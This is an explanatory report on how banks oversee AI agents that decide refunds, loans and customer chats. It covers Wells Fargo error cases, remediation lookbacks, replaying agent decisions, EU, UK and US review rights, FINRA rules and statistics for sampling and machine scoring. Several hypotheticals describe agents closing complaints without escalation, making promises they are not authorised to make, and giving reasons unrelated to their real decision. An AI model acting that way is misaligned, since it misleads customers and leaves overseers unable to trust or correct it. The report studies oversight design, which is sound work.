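In another Wells Fargo case, employees did take part in the decision. From at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system flagged deposit accounts that might contain a fraudulent deposit, and employees reviewed them. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and any others the customer had. Customers couldn't reach their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank has since had to pay more than a million of them a total of over $160 million in compensation.

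A second employee who checked one of these freezes would probably ask whether the system had raised a flag and whether her colleague had followed the procedure, and the answer to both could be yes. The procedure itself caused the harm, because it froze the whole account when holding the suspect deposit would often have been enough. Wells Fargo later switched to holding single deposits where it could. Errors like this do more harm to customers who have no other money. Bank of America used an automated fraud filter on cards that paid unemployment benefits, and if such a filter wrongly blocks a customer's card, she may have nothing left for rent or food.

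A bank's internal rule can also differ from what it has told its customers. Wells Fargo promised to waive the monthly fee on some accounts if the customer made "10 or more debit card purchases and/or payments" in a month. From April 2012 to November 2020, it counted only debit card transactions that posted before the month's statement closed. The bank wrongly refused waivers to more than four million account holders and is paying them over $141 million, about $35 each. A reviewer who counted the card transactions would have agreed with the software every time and could have found the mistake only by reading the account brochure.

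Planting errors in the reviewers' queue doesn't solve this problem. The bank builds its test cases from decisions it believes are correct, so if it is wrong about the rule, the test cases will be wrong too. Reviewers could then catch every planted error and still approve every real refusal based on the same mistake.

The number of fee errors at Wells Fargo suggests that a larger sample would not have helped much. The errors affected about 3,200 accounts over seven years and four months, or roughly 1.2 a day. Reviewers who checked 2% of decisions and recognised 80% of the wrong ones would have found the first after 52 days on average. If they recognised none, they would have found nothing even by reading every file. The bank hasn't published how many decisions it checked, so it may have checked very few.

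### How a lookback works

Once a bank knows that a rule was wrong, it has to find everyone the rule harmed. For example, if an AI agent has been refusing mortgage modifications because of an inflated fee like Wells Fargo's, the bank has to find every customer who was refused because of that fee.

The bank first writes down the rule the agent applied, the rule it should have applied, and the dates when the two differed. It should take the correct rule from the program's official text, since the bank's own manual may contain the same mistake. It should also check the rest of the calculation, because Wells Fargo's first disclosure missed related errors that affected about 245 of the 870 customers in its November 2018 filing.

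Next, the bank lists everyone the fault could have affected. It should build the list from the loan ledger, because the agent's log leaves out people the agent never assessed. The list should also include borrowers the agent accepted, who may have got worse terms than they should have, and applicants who gave up halfway through.

Using the information it had on the day of the decision, the bank then recalculates each case twice, once with the wrong rule, which should reproduce the decision on file, and once with the right rule, which gives the decision the customer should have received.

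| Does the wrong rule reproduce the old decision? | Does the right rule change it? | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compensates the customer |
| Yes | No | Closes the case but keeps it for later checks |
| No | Yes or no | Looks for missing data or another fault |

Without the first calculation, the bank could easily miss the cases in the last row. A customer may have suffered from a different mistake.

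Setting compensation is harder than finding the mistake, because the bank has to estimate what would have happened without it. Wells Fargo at first sent most of the affected borrowers between $5,000 and $15,000. For people who had lost their homes, the court settlements started from 38% of the unpaid loan, then subtracted what the bank had already paid and a further amount for each six months the borrower was behind. A borrower who owed $200,000 and had received $15,000 would get another $61,000 before the deduction for being behind. The supplemental settlement guaranteed each borrower at least $14,000 and included a separate fund for severe emotional distress.

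The amount of the unpaid loan was only a rough measure of what people had lost. The homeowners' expert put the first group's total losses at $65 million, including lost equity and the extra cost of renting. The two sides also disagreed about when to value the homes. Wells Fargo wanted to use the date of foreclosure, when prices had fallen so far that many owners had no equity to lose.

Years of delay also make people harder to find. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020), 57 of the first 510 notices came back undeliverable. By August 2020, 16 people had still not received one, and four of them had died. Under the original terms, money from uncashed checks would have gone to other class members. After the judge objected, the parties agreed to hold it for the missing people in state unclaimed-property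 funds.

Finally, the bank tests whether its list is complete. It can take a random sample of the customers it left out and work through their original documents by hand. A sample of 299 without an error is too small, because it only limits the error rate to about 1%, so there could still be nearly 1,000 victims among 100,000 excluded customers. To lower that limit to 100 victims, the bank would need 2,995 cases without an error.

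Complaints provide a second test of the search. Suppose the bank's search listed 800 victims. The bank then goes through old complaints and confirms that the fault affected 50 of the people who complained, but finds only 40 of them on the list. The search has probably found about 80% of the victims, so the true total may be nearer 1,000. The estimate is rough, since people who complain may have better records than those who don't. But any confirmed victim missing from the list shows that the bank needs to search again.

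### Replaying an AI agent's decision

Wells Fargo's software used a formula, so the bank could rerun it with old data. An AI agent's decision also depends on the model, its instructions and whatever it looked up at the time. To reconstruct that decision, a bank needs to keep at least the following:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model made the decision, and how the bank had configured it |
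| Full instructions, including any policy text the agent retrieved | Whether the agent was following a wrong rule |
| Customer data as it stood at the time | What the agent could have known, even if the account has since changed |
| Every tool call, with the request and the result | Which dates the agent searched, for example, and which transactions came back |
| Blocked attempts, retries and approvals | Whether the agent tried something else first, and what a person approved |
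| Final action and ledger entry | Whether the decision took effect |

The bank also has to be able to trust the log. Nian and colleagues describe records in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes to an entry can be detected. In their tests, checking actions before execution and keeping these records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a refund.

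Even with complete records, running the case again may give a different answer. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) ran the same 32 invented financial cases, with the same instructions, through four releases of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, over 185 days. The second release reproduced all of the first one's usual decisions, but the third and fourth each changed three of them, though not the same three. All the changes were towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". The new answers may have been better, but a reviewer can't use them to explain what the older model did.

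The company that supplies the model can also remove the controls a bank needs for an exact replay. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and setting it to zero makes the output more repeatable. When Han tried to do this with Claude Opus 5, the service rejected the request. Even when the settings could be fixed, the decisions were not always repeatable. A small model on a local computer gave its usual decision in all 320 runs at temperature zero, but a hosted model fixed to a dated release gave a different decision in 1 of 320 runs. Han treats this as proof that replay can fail, not as an estimate of how often it does.

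A bank shouldn't decide who gets compensation by running the agent again. Suppose a fault makes the agent refuse 30% of the valid claims of a certain type. If the bank reruns the case of a customer it wrongly refused, there is a 70% chance that the agent will accept the claim, and the bank might conclude that the fault didn't cause her refusal. Repeated runs can help engineers find the cause. To decide compensation, the bank should apply the correct rule to the facts on file and compare the result with what the customer got. If the rule calls for judgment, a person has to decide the case afresh.

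### Four ways to find a hidden error

A bank can look for such errors before anyone reports one. The options differ mainly in what they compare the agent's decisions with.

| Method | What the bank compares | Would it have found the inflated fee? | Would it have found the borrowers marked as dead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Two lists that should match, such as overdue loans and completed assessments | No, because every refusal was on file | Yes |
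| Independent recalculation | The recorded decision and one worked out separately from the official rule | Yes | Only if it started from all overdue loans |
| Complaints | The bank's record and the customer's account | Possibly, if someone noticed a pattern | Possibly, if a borrower got in touch |
| Outcome data | The decision and what happened afterwards | Probably not from foreclosures alone | Possibly, if the borrower went on making payments |

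Reconciliation is cheap and quick because software can compare two lists every night. But like a control total, it can't show that a decision was right.

The best way to find a wrong formula is to recalculate the results independently. Once the bank has built the second calculation, it can use it on every case. The people who build it must work from the original law, contract or brochure and not copy the agent's instructions. A second AI model may be a poor substitute, since models from different companies sometimes made the same mistake in Rupawalla's tests.

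Customers can spot some errors that the bank misses, such as a record that wrongly lists them as dead. But they complain only about harm they can see, and the inflated fee never appeared on a bill. Small losses are also easy to overlook. Between 2011 and 2019, Wells Fargo charged $26.5 million in wrong late fees on more than 688,000 car loans because it had recorded payment deferrals incorrectly or not at all. That is about $39 an account, which many people would pay without arguing. A complaint about one fee also looks like an isolated error unless someone groups complaints by cause.

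Outcome data can mislead when the decision itself affects the outcome. A homeowner who is refused a loan modification is more likely to lose her home, so a high foreclosure rate among refused borrowers may look like evidence that the bank was right to refuse them. Outcomes are more useful when the decision doesn't cause them, as when a bank finds out after a fraud freeze whether the deposit was genuine. If most of the deposits that triggered freezes turn out to be genuine, the rule needs to change, even if employees followed it correctly.

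## Can a customer's challenge serve as the human review?

If a bank lets an AI agent refuse loans without an employee's approval, the first employee to read a refusal may be the one who handles the applicant's complaint. UK law now largely allows this, and EU law allows it on narrower grounds. US law gives refused applicants a right to the reasons but no general right to human review.

| Rule | When it applies | What the customer can demand |
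|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, with "solely automated" meaning no meaningful human involvement | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | The check on whether she can repay involves automated processing | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review |
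| Regulation B (US) | A lender turns down her application | The specific main reasons |
| Regulation E (US) | She reports an error in an electronic transfer in time | An investigation, and a correction if the bank finds an error |

### What European customers can demand

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits some automated decisions by default. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the customer expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or EU or national law authorises it.

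A bank that relies on the consent or contract exception must at least let the customer get a person involved, give her side and contest the decision. It normally has a month to respond to her request. Offering an appeal doesn't justify an automated refusal unless the exception also applies.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. A freeze that leaves a customer without rent money would probably count too. Refusing a $200 refund is less certain to count, although the refusal could have a legal effect if the bank owed the customer the money.

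*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes the UK's move from a general prohibition on automated decisions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't cover earlier decisions. UK banks can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, provided they tell the customer about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter limits.

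The EU may loosen Article 22 as well. National governments' first draft dropped the European Commission's plan to restructure the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU kept the customer's right, but its preamble would let a company automate a decision that a person could also take. This would help a lender argue that a contract makes automation necessary. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament begin only when its members agree theirs, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current article applies until the Council and Parliament adopt a final text.

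The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) already goes further for consumer loans. It has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most such loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. An applicant has a right to human intervention whenever the check on whether she can repay involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. She can ask for a clear explanation, give her view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision, as Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II consumer credit legislation for the digital age* explains. The lender must also tell her about these rights.

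Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. If a country is late, an applicant generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private bank. A lender that works in several countries therefore has to check each country's law before designing a single review procedure.

### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a loan refusal in Germany (case C-634/21). A bank had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but wouldn't disclose the weight of each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

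The Court of Justice asked whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether it significantly affected the applicant. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA's software had done automatically. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases, so the effect was significant. The Court of Justice concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

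The court wanted to close a gap. If the bank's refusal alone had counted as the decision, SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

An AI agent and the employee who approves its proposals work for the same bank, so that gap doesn't arise and the judgment doesn't settle their case. But if the agent recommended refusals and employees followed almost all of them without looking further, the bank would have trouble arguing that the court's reasoning didn't apply. The court set no percentage, and to show that employees read the files, the bank would need more than an approval rate, such as records of which files they opened and how many planted errors they caught.

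### Approval that leaves a decision automated

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

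Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Profiling means using personal data to predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

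Suppose an agent recommends refusing a loan. The four kinds of review would probably have these results:

| Review of the refusal | Is it probably a solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| Blocking approval by someone who reads the evidence and can change the answer | No |
| Blocking approval by someone who sees one line of reasons and clicks | Yes, because she adds nothing to the agent's decision |
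| Exception-only escalation | Yes for refusals that no trigger sends to a person |
| Batch sign-off of 500 refusals after reading 20 | Yes for most or all of the other 480 |
| Post-execution sampling | Yes, because the person arrives after the decision |

A bank whose reviewers approve an AI agent's decisions without properly checking them may be worse off than one that openly automates. It pays for the reviewers, and if it believes a person made each decision, it may never tell applicants how to challenge one.

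### What the bank has to explain

An applicant can't contest a decision well without knowing how the bank reached it. The Court of Justice dealt with this in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract (C-203/22). The phone company had refused the customer because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had automatically assessed the customer's finances as inadequate.

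Under the GDPR, the customer could ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court said this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use either to contest the result. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the outcome.

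For a refused loan, a useful explanation might be: "We counted your monthly income as €2,100. At €2,600, we would have approved the loan." If the applicant earns €2,700, she can see that the bank has misread a payslip and knows which document to send.

An AI agent can easily write a sentence like this, but the reason it gives may have had little to do with its decision, so the bank should test the explanation before sending it. It could run the application 20 times with an income of €2,100 and 20 times with €2,600. If the agent refused the loan 19 times at the lower income and twice at the higher one, income clearly mattered. If it refused about equally often at both, the bank would have to look for another cause.

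Companies often say that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court did not let them refuse on that ground alone. A company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs its interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know.

### Reasons and investigations in the United States

Under Regulation B, the US lending rule with the 30-day notice deadline, a refused applicant can learn that her income was too low for the loan. If the lender had her income wrong, she can correct it and apply again, but she has no general right to have an employee reconsider the refusal. If the mistake is in her credit report, another federal law lets her dispute it with the credit bureau, which usually has 30 days to investigate. The lender doesn't have to reopen her application even if the bureau corrects the report.

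Customers have stronger rights over errors in electronic transfers. Suppose the hotel charged the customer's debit card twice, and she reports it on Monday 2 March 2026. Under Regulation E:

- The bank has ten business days, until 16 March, to investigate and decide.
- If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days in most cases, or 90 days for a debit card purchase like this one, which gives it until 31 May. But by 16 March it must provisionally credit the disputed $200 to her account.
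- It must correct an error within one business day of finding it, and report the result to her within three business days of finishing.
- If it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it used.

The provisional credit means that a slow investigation costs the customer less than a slow approval queue. Different rules cover credit cards.

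Regulation E requires the bank to investigate but doesn't require a person to do it. A bank could send the dispute to the same agent that refused the refund, and if the agent searches the same wrong dates, it will probably refuse again. The customer also loses her right to this investigation if she doesn't report the error within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows it.

### How many errors do customers report?

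Customers can find mistakes that no reviewer could see in the file. For example, the agent might refuse the hotel claim because the hotel has already refunded $200, even though that refund was for a different stay. Only the customer and the hotel know this. But the customer has to notice the mistake, decide that complaining is worth the trouble, and reach somebody who recognises that she is right.

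Suppose 60 of the invented bank's 100 isolated errors a day cost the customer money and 40 are in her favour. If customers notice half of the 60 and complain about a third of those they notice, the bank receives ten justified complaints. Reviewers who recognise 80% of these correct eight errors. That is five times as many as they would find in a 2% random sample, but approval before execution would have stopped 80.

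Reviewers also find more errors per file by reviewing complaints than by random sampling. If another 40 customers challenge correct refusals, reviewers read 50 files to correct eight errors, compared with 200 files in the random sample to find an average of 1.6.

Customers won't complain about the 40 errors in their favour, so a manager who judges the agent by complaints alone can misjudge it. If she makes the refund rules more generous until complaints fall, the agent may be paying hundreds of invalid claims while her figures show only an improvement.

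The bank can compare complaints with sampling for systematic errors too. Suppose a fault causes wrongful refusals, and the same shares of customers notice and complain. Each wrongful refusal then has a 13.3% chance of leading to a complaint that the bank recognises as justified (½ × ⅓ × 0.8), so on average the first such complaint comes from one of the first 7.5 customers. But if customers take two weeks to complain, the bank learns of the fault later:

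| Wrongful refusals a day | Average time to first find with a 2% sample | Average time to first find from complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 days | 14.2 days |
| 10 | 6.25 days | 14.8 days |
| 1 | 62.5 days | 21.5 days |

Sampling finds a fault faster than complaints do unless the fault affects only a few customers a day, so a bank should use both. The shares and the two-week delay are invented, and customers would probably report far fewer small losses.

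Figures on challenges are hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have complained. For example, Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, makes private insurers report what happens to appeals. KFF, a health research organisation, counted 3.2 million requests for treatment that these insurers refused in full or in part in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part.

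The 81.7% overturn rate covers only the refusals that people appealed. Most people didn't appeal, so successful appeals amount to only 9.6% of all refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged refusal was right, to about 82%, if unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as challenged ones. The figures can't narrow this range, since people may appeal mostly when they have a strong case, or may give up even when they do. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because some succeed when a doctor sends documents that the insurer didn't have the first time.

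A bank can narrow the range of possible error rates for its own agent by having people make fresh decisions on a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged. It should report the numbers of decisions, challenges and changed outcomes together, and separate refusals that were wrong on the original evidence from those changed because of new evidence. A refusal changed by new evidence may still reveal a fault if the agent should have asked for the missing document.

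### What a real reconsideration needs

A customer's challenge has to reach a person before anyone can reconsider the decision. If an applicant writes "This can't be right, can somebody check?", the agent may simply repeat its reasons and close the conversation. The bank then has no record of a challenge, and its challenge rate looks reassuringly low. Software should let customers reach a person without requiring specific legal terms.

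The employee who takes the case needs the authority to change the result. If she can only ask the lending team to think again, the lending team is the real reviewer. She must also be able to carry out the new decision, by posting the refund or reopening the application, and she needs enough time to read the evidence. An employee with a target of 100 challenges a day has less than five minutes for each.

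The employee who reviews the challenge must be able to take new evidence into account. Suppose a customer challenges one of the overseas refusals caused by the misread date and sends a receipt that spells out the month. If the employee's screen shows only the agent's summary, "claim made after the time limit", she will compare it with the policy and find that the refusal follows the rule. She can find the error only if she reads the receipt and works out the date herself.

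For the same reason, she should decide what the customer is due before she sees the agent's answer, and she shouldn't report to the manager who approved it. Even then, a review inside the bank can repeat the bank's mistakes. In the UK, customers who are unhappy with a firm's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. It found for the customer in 37% of the complaints it resolved in the year to March 2024, usually after the firm had already given its own answer. But it received only about 200,000 complaints that year, while firms receive three to four million a year. Customers who go to the ombudsman may have unusually strong cases, so the 37% doesn't measure how often firms get complaints wrong overall.

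The reviewer should also record why the original decision was wrong, so that the bank can search for other customers with the same problem. UK complaint rules already require firms to look for the root causes of complaints and to consider whether customers who haven't complained are also owed something. If the date fault causes 50 wrongful refusals a day, the agent will have wrongly refused about 700 customers by the time the bank recognises the first justified complaint. Only one in six of them will complain, so a bank that refunds only those who do would leave nearly 600 people without the money it owes them.

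## How should a bank sample an AI agent's conversations with customers?

A bank can hold a refund while somebody checks it, but a customer in a live chat expects an answer within seconds. Suppose an agent sends about seven replies in each conversation and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to approve each one. Approval then adds three and a half minutes to a conversation even if the reviewer is always free. If each reviewer has her own queue and is busy 90% of the time, each reply waits another four and a half minutes on average before she reads it, and approval adds 35 minutes in total. Most customers would give up, so the bank has to do most of its checking after the agent has replied.

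### Steps that can still wait

Some parts of a conversation don't need an immediate answer. If a customer complains about a fee, the agent can take the details, tell her a colleague will decide, and give her a date. UK firms normally have weeks to send a final answer to a complaint, so a day in an approval queue does little harm. The agent can also ask about a customer's savings and plans, then have an adviser approve the product recommendation before she sees it.

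Such holds are harder to enforce than a hold on a payment. To pay someone, the agent has to call other software, which can block the payment, but it can make a recommendation or a promise just by writing to the customer. An agent that must wait for a complaint decision may still write "I'm sure you'll get this back", and the customer will reasonably take that as the bank's answer. Software therefore has to check each reply before the customer sees it and hold any that seem to decide a complaint or recommend a product. The software will miss some, so reviewers should look for them in the sample.

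The bank can also approve standard answers before launch. For example, an employee checks a paragraph about early repayment charges, and the agent must send it unaltered. One approval then covers thousands of conversations, but any mistake the employee misses is repeated in all of them.

### What the UK's Consumer Duty requires

The UK's Consumer Duty rules require financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. The rules cover products, price, customer support, and whether customers understand what the firm tells them. They don't specify how many conversations a bank must read.

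The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) reviews how firms monitor customer outcomes, using board reports and a survey of 56 firms. Some firms tracked activity, such as how many reviews staff had completed, without defining a good or bad outcome for the customer. A bank that reports only that it read 2% of its AI agent's chats would make the same mistake. At one of the better firms, staff who found a poor outcome reopened the case, corrected it, updated the customer and coached the employee.

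Where a bank would coach an employee, it can change an AI agent's instructions and rerun the conversation in a test environment. It should then check later conversations too, to see whether the problem continues. One firm in the FCA's review found that some live chats were unclear and that some customers had to contact it repeatedly. It agreed a list of fixes, but was later still passing customers from one employee to another.

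The Consumer Duty also applies to AI agents. According to Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, the Mills Review, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, states that firms stay responsible for customer outcomes even when AI acts autonomously. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the duty itself will not change. The FCA promised guidance on good and poor practice for later in 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) advises firms to watch for it while they work on governance and customer outcomes.

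### What FINRA requires of brokers

FINRA is the self-regulatory organisation for US broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. Its rules apply to those firms, not to banks themselves, so they cover an agent that a bank's brokerage subsidiary uses to talk to investors but not the bank's own agent answering questions about a checking account.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* classifies written messages by how many retail investors they reach within 30 days. Messages that reach 25 or fewer are correspondence, and the rest are retail communications. A registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA qualification, must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. One exception is for messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products.

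Firms don't have to approve correspondence in advance, but FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires written procedures for reviewing it. The review must identify customer complaints and instructions, among other things. A registered principal must conduct the review and record it in writing, so scoring by software alone would be hard to reconcile with the rule. In its advice on chatbots, FINRA adds that a firm that doesn't review all correspondence before use must train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them.

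A chatbot's messages can count as either correspondence or retail communications. An exchange with one investor is probably correspondence, while a standard reply sent to more than 25 investors is probably a retail communication, according to RumbergerKirk's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*. If an agent that writes its own replies praises the same bond fund in much the same words to 26 investors in a month, the firm may find that a principal should have approved the text before the first investor saw it. The firm can avoid this by limiting the agent to approved text whenever it promotes a product.

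FINRA acknowledges that approval before use is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because of their speed and volume. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let each firm decide which retail communications need approval before use. The firm would consider eight factors, including the product's complexity, whether the message makes a recommendation, whether it seems tailored to one person, and the firm's past problems with its communications. The ban on false or misleading statements would stay. Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and firms must follow the current rule unless FINRA changes it. According to a FINRA rule filing, two commenters on an earlier proposal for risk-based review of correspondence and transactions argued that the flexibility would weaken supervision.

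FINRA's annual oversight report of 9 December 2025 was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant section, *GenAI*, warns that an agent may act without human approval, exceed its authority or lack specialist knowledge. FINRA asks firms to consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track what the agent does. For generative AI in general, it suggests logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and checking regularly for errors and bias. Ruppert's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes conversational agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, but adds that FINRA's observations create no new requirements. Brokers, like UK banks, therefore have to decide for themselves how to sample conversations.

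### Five questions for the reviewer

Suppose a customer writes that the bank has charged her another £12 late fee, that she lost her job in June, and that she can't keep up. The agent correctly explains when her payment was due and how the fee works, then closes the chat. It should have recognised that she was making a complaint and was in financial difficulty, and passed her to a person.

A reviewer who gives the conversation one overall mark could easily pass it. A form with separate questions makes that harder:

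| Item | Question | What the reviewer needs besides the transcript | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Was every statement true for this customer on that day? | Account records, current fees, the agent's searches | Calls a transfer free when her account charges for it |
| Suitability | Did any recommendation fit her needs and circumstances? | Her income, savings, plans and existing products | Suggests a one-year fixed deposit although she needs the money in March |
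| Missed vulnerability | Did she reveal something that should have changed how the bank treated her? | Earlier contacts and notes on her account | Sends login steps to a widow who writes that her husband always dealt with the bank |
| Missed complaint | Did she express dissatisfaction that the bank should have recorded? | The complaints register | Explains a repeated charge to an angry customer and records a general enquiry |
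| Failure to hand over | Should a person have taken over, and did one? | The staff queue and the time of the first human reply | Offers links to help pages after she asks twice for a person |

In the UK, "vulnerability" means that something such as a customer's health, finances or recent life events makes her more likely to suffer harm. The suitability question is a legal one in the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest applies if a broker-dealer's AI recommends a security to a retail customer. The commission's examiners also plan to check whether algorithms give advice that fits investors' profiles, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*.

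Reviewers should answer each question "pass", "fail" or "did not arise". The third answer prevents the common mistake of counting a conversation as a pass when the question did not arise. If 200 of the week's 10,000 conversations contain a complaint and the agent misses every one, that mistake gives the agent a 98% pass rate on the complaint question. The bank should instead divide the 200 misses by the 200 complaints, which gives a miss rate of 100%.

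A random sample of 200 conversations would contain only about four of those complaints. To find more, the bank can start with customers who later made a formal complaint by phone or letter and read their earlier chats. If a customer had already made the same complaint to the agent, the agent missed it. This method finds examples quickly, but it won't show how often the agent misses complaints overall, because it leaves out customers who gave up.

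When an agent hands a customer over to staff, the reviewer should also check what happened after the chat ended. Even a correct transfer is a failure for the customer if nobody in the queue answers until the next day.

### Sampling by topic, customer and length

If the sample is purely random, reviewers spend most of their time on balance enquiries and forgotten passwords. The bank can keep part of the sample random and draw the rest from conversations where a wrong answer could do lasting harm, such as those about arrears, fraud, bereavement or investments. It then has to weight the results, as it does for refunds. The random part should include everything filed under "other", because an agent that fails to recognise a complaint will also file it under the wrong topic.

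To sample by customer group, the bank should start from its own account records. If it relies on the agent to identify vulnerable customers, it will sample only those the agent noticed. The records have gaps too. One firm in the FCA's review found that its software did not always recognise gambling payments, which can be a sign of trouble.

The FCA also criticises combining all vulnerable customers in one figure. One firm did this instead of separating health, financial resilience and life events, saying that the numbers were too low to split. Low numbers are a real difficulty, but a bank can solve it by reading more conversations from each group. If 30 recently bereaved customers contact the agent each week, a random sample of 200 conversations will, at best, include one of them in most weeks. Reviewers could read all 30 in two and a half hours, at five minutes each.

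Errors build up over a long conversation as they do over a long task. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 0.3% of replies, independently of one another:

| Replies in the conversation | Conversations a week | Chance of at least one mistake | Conversations with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,000 | 1.2% | 84 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 3.0% | 74 |
| 30 | 500 | 8.6% | 43 |

Long conversations are worth sampling at a higher rate because they can contain mistakes that short ones can't, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting that the customer has already asked for a person. The bank can also compare errors per reply in short and long conversations to find out whether the agent gets worse as a conversation goes on. The longest 5% of conversations make up more than a fifth of those with a mistake, but they also take much longer to read. If the error rate per reply is the same, a reviewer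 finds about as many faulty conversations per hour whichever length she reads.

A bank should also sample very short conversations. A customer who leaves after one reply may have got what she needed or given up. If she phones the bank an hour later with the same question, she probably gave up.

### Why satisfaction scores miss wrong answers

Customers can judge whether the agent was quick and polite, but often can't tell whether its answers were correct. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her transfer is free, she may give it five stars before discovering the charge a week later.

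Suppose the agent gives 200 customers a wrong answer in a week, and 40 of them notice during the chat and rate the conversation one out of five. If everyone else gives an average of 4.5, the overall score is 4.49. If the number of wrong answers doubles and 80 customers notice, the score falls only to 4.47. A manager is unlikely to investigate such a small drop. The example also assumes that every customer answers the survey, and in practice many don't.

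Customer feedback is useful for finding confusing explanations and slow service. One firm that the FCA commends combined it with complaints, performance figures and tests of actual outcomes. A bank can also use low ratings to choose extra conversations to review, as long as it doesn't treat high ratings as proof that the other conversations were sound.

### Scoring every conversation by machine

A second language model can read all 10,000 conversations, answer the form's questions about each one and flag any that seem to contain a failure. People could read only a few hundred in the same week. But the model misses some failures and raises false alarms, as the people who review refunds do, so the bank can't treat the share it flags as the failure rate.

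Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is its catch rate, and specificity is the share of sound conversations that it passes. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Suppose the scorer flags 5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Then

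(0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.023

so about 2.3% of conversations are faulty, less than half the share the scorer flagged. The counts show where the difference comes from:

| | Scorer flags it | Scorer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversations | 207 | 23 | 230 |
| Sound conversations | 293 | 9,477 | 9,770 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Almost 59% of the flags are false alarms, because sound conversations are so common that even 3% of them outnumber the real failures. If the bank checked only flagged conversations, it would correct the false alarms but never learn about the 23 failures that the scorer missed.

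The estimated true rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 3.4% at a specificity of 98%, 1.2% at 96%, and zero at 95%, where false alarms alone would account for every flag. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

Banks therefore need to test the scorer on many conversations to use the correction. If people confirm that 500 conversations are sound and the scorer flags 15 of them, the measured false alarm rate is 3%. But the 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%, so the true rate of faulty conversations could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%, even if the bank knows the scorer's sensitivity exactly.

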